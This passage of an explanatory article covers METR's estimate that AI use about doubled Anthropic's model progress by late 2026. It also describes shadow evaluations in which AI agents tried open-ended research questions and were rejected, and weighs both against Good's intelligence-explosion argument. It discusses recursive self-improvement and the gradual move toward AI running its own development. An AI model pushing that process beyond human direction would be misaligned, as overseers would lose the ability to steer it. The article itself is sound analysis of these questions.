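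METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and it later estimated 1.7 times for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue for a single jump, with ordinary progress before and after it. METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and found that it "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

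"Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points per year. As with chess ratings, a point may not represent the same real improvement at every level, so part of the acceleration could come from the choice of scale.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that the computing power Anthropic used for training did not explain the acceleration, because it had kept growing but no faster than before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It stressed that this number was very uncertain, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

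If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have worked at 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. That help would therefore have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This figure covers only the effect of AI use added since the earlier period, because Anthropic's staff already had coding assistants then.

The staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls in October, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported half that with Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, since people gave them with little effort and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers elsewhere who reported a far smaller gain, a median increase of 1.4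 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR was sceptical even of that.

The staff's answers and METR's estimate could still both be right. If AI made 55% of the company's research work 12 times as fast and did nothing for the rest, the work would take 45% + 55%/12, or about half as long as before, so the pace would about double. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the pace would rise to only 2.2 times the old one until AI could help with the remaining 45%.

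| Estimate | What it measures | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | Their own productivity | About 12 times |
| Kwa | Researchers' output, inferred from merged code | More than 2 times |
| METR survey of technical workers | Value of their own work | 1.4–2 times (median) |
| Anthropic, with Opus 5.5 | Progress of its models | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, with Haiku 5.5 | Progress of its models | 1.7 times |
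| METR, from test scores | Progress of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| METR, overall judgement | Progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times |

METR listed reasons why its own estimate might be too low or too high, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of part of the report, includes them. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index had sometimes underestimated models' growing effect in the real world. It could be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

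The most important reservation is that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, as Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Companies can train models directly on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Much of a researcher's work is messier, and a model might improve at tests much faster than at deciding what to investigate.

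Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might limit further progress. METR was free to publish its general conclusions and to say where they depended on missing evidence. METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

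Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could be "a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

Both of his reasons are plausible, but the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Evidence of rapid progress might attract investors, while evidence of danger might put them off. METR was not paid, which makes its judgement more credible than Anthropic's own, but it depended on Anthropic for all of its data and much of the explanation of what the data meant.

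### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the kind of work that METR's index leaves out. They call their method a shadow evaluation. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team credit the idea to co-authors at the UK's AI Security Institute. It works as follows:

1. The team takes the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, so an agent cannot have learned the answer in training or find it on the web.
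2. An AI agent receives the question, several days and a generous budget, and writes its own paper.
3. The original authors, who have spent months on the same question, grade the agent's paper as they would grade a submission to a conference.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas a language model can adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from the data such a model started with. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and more money for renting processors to run experiments.

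The team rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personas scored 2 and the other scored 1. Before seeing any results, twelve of the team's collaborators had estimated the chance that an agent would earn at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%.

The agents handled the engineering better than the collaborators had predicted. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. People stepped in to patch a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The agents also reported their failed experiments honestly.

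Their first ideas were reasonable too, and resembled the ones the authors had started with. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave them up at the first disappointing result. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It spent its remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

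The agents could also ask a separate AI reviewer for feedback. In about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer of this kind could be used to train better researchers, in which case the weakness might not last long. But both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewer could recognise good research or just rejected everything.

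The team repeated the second test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software to check that the result did not depend on one model. This agent improved on the earlier one by finding a dataset in which the change had really occurred. But it spent its whole budget in a little over two days, ran experiments too small to support its claims, and contributed nothing new.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. They also had only days to do work that had taken the authors months, though agents that left half their budget unspent would probably not have done much better with more time.

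The core team acknowledged that some of its members were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was close. The test does not establish how well the best AI systems of late 2026 would do, because the team could not use Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, and the unreleased models in METR's assessment were newer still. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research.

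The two studies are compatible. Anthropic told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people, who could supply the judgement that the agents lacked. An agent that runs experiments correctly is very useful to a researcher who knows which ones to run. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended questions. If most of it comes from raising scores on well-defined measures, agents could greatly accelerate progress even if they never write a good paper.

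### What this means for Good's argument

The agents that failed to match two teams of NeurIPS authors were not ultraintelligent machines in Good's sense, so neither study tests what such a machine could do. But the results are relevant to two later steps in his argument.

One step in Good's argument is a machine designing a better machine. By late 2026, AI was helping to develop its successors on a much larger scale than when AlphaEvolve shortened the training of Gemini by 1%, or when the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the software around a fixed model, but people still chose the direction of the work. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

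This is still what Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls weak recursion, because AI does not yet run the whole process on its own. But METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The change from weak to strong recursion could therefore be gradual, and Anthropic's index, if its ratings are sound, is one way to track it.

Good's argument also needs a step he left out, that the gains stay large enough and arrive quickly enough to add up to an explosion. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns would probably slow progress unless some other input grew very fast. It now reports no strong diminishing returns, and no bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in its latest view.

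A single year of faster progress is not enough to show that the speedup is self-reinforcing. Suppose the old pace was one unit of progress a year. If AI doubled the pace once, the next three years would bring 2, 2 and 2 units, a total of 6. If the pace doubled every year, they would bring 2, 4 and 8, a total of 14. The two cases are identical in the first year, and METR had only about a year of faster progress to examine.

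The amount of extra effort also matters. If Anthropic doubled its pace with twice as much research effort, returns are high. If doubling the pace took a hundred times as much work by AI agents, returns may be falling steeply, and the pace would stop rising once the company could no longer multiply the number of agents. METR saw Anthropic's spending on agents, the kind of figure that Cunningham and colleagues had looked for but not found, but the public still cannot use it to estimate returns.

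### Forecasts after METR's report

The report led many people to expect automated AI research sooner. Mowshowitz thought a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet an obstacle. He judged progress to be several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also quoted the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data on automation and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. Todd thought nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

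Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said her own reading of the report was that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

Some forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, at or below the bottom of METR's range. His error is a reason to take rapid change seriously, but it does not show that the forecasts with the shortest timelines are right. Naam still expected diminishing returns to prevent a runaway process unless there was a conceptual breakthrough, and the sceptics on the team behind the shadow evaluations doubted that one was imminent.

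Todd's extrapolation is weakest near the end. Companies are likely to start by automating the tasks that AI does best, so the last quarter of the work may take much longer to automate than the first. If the failures in the shadow evaluations are typical, the last quarter will include deciding when evidence is good enough and when to abandon an idea. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.
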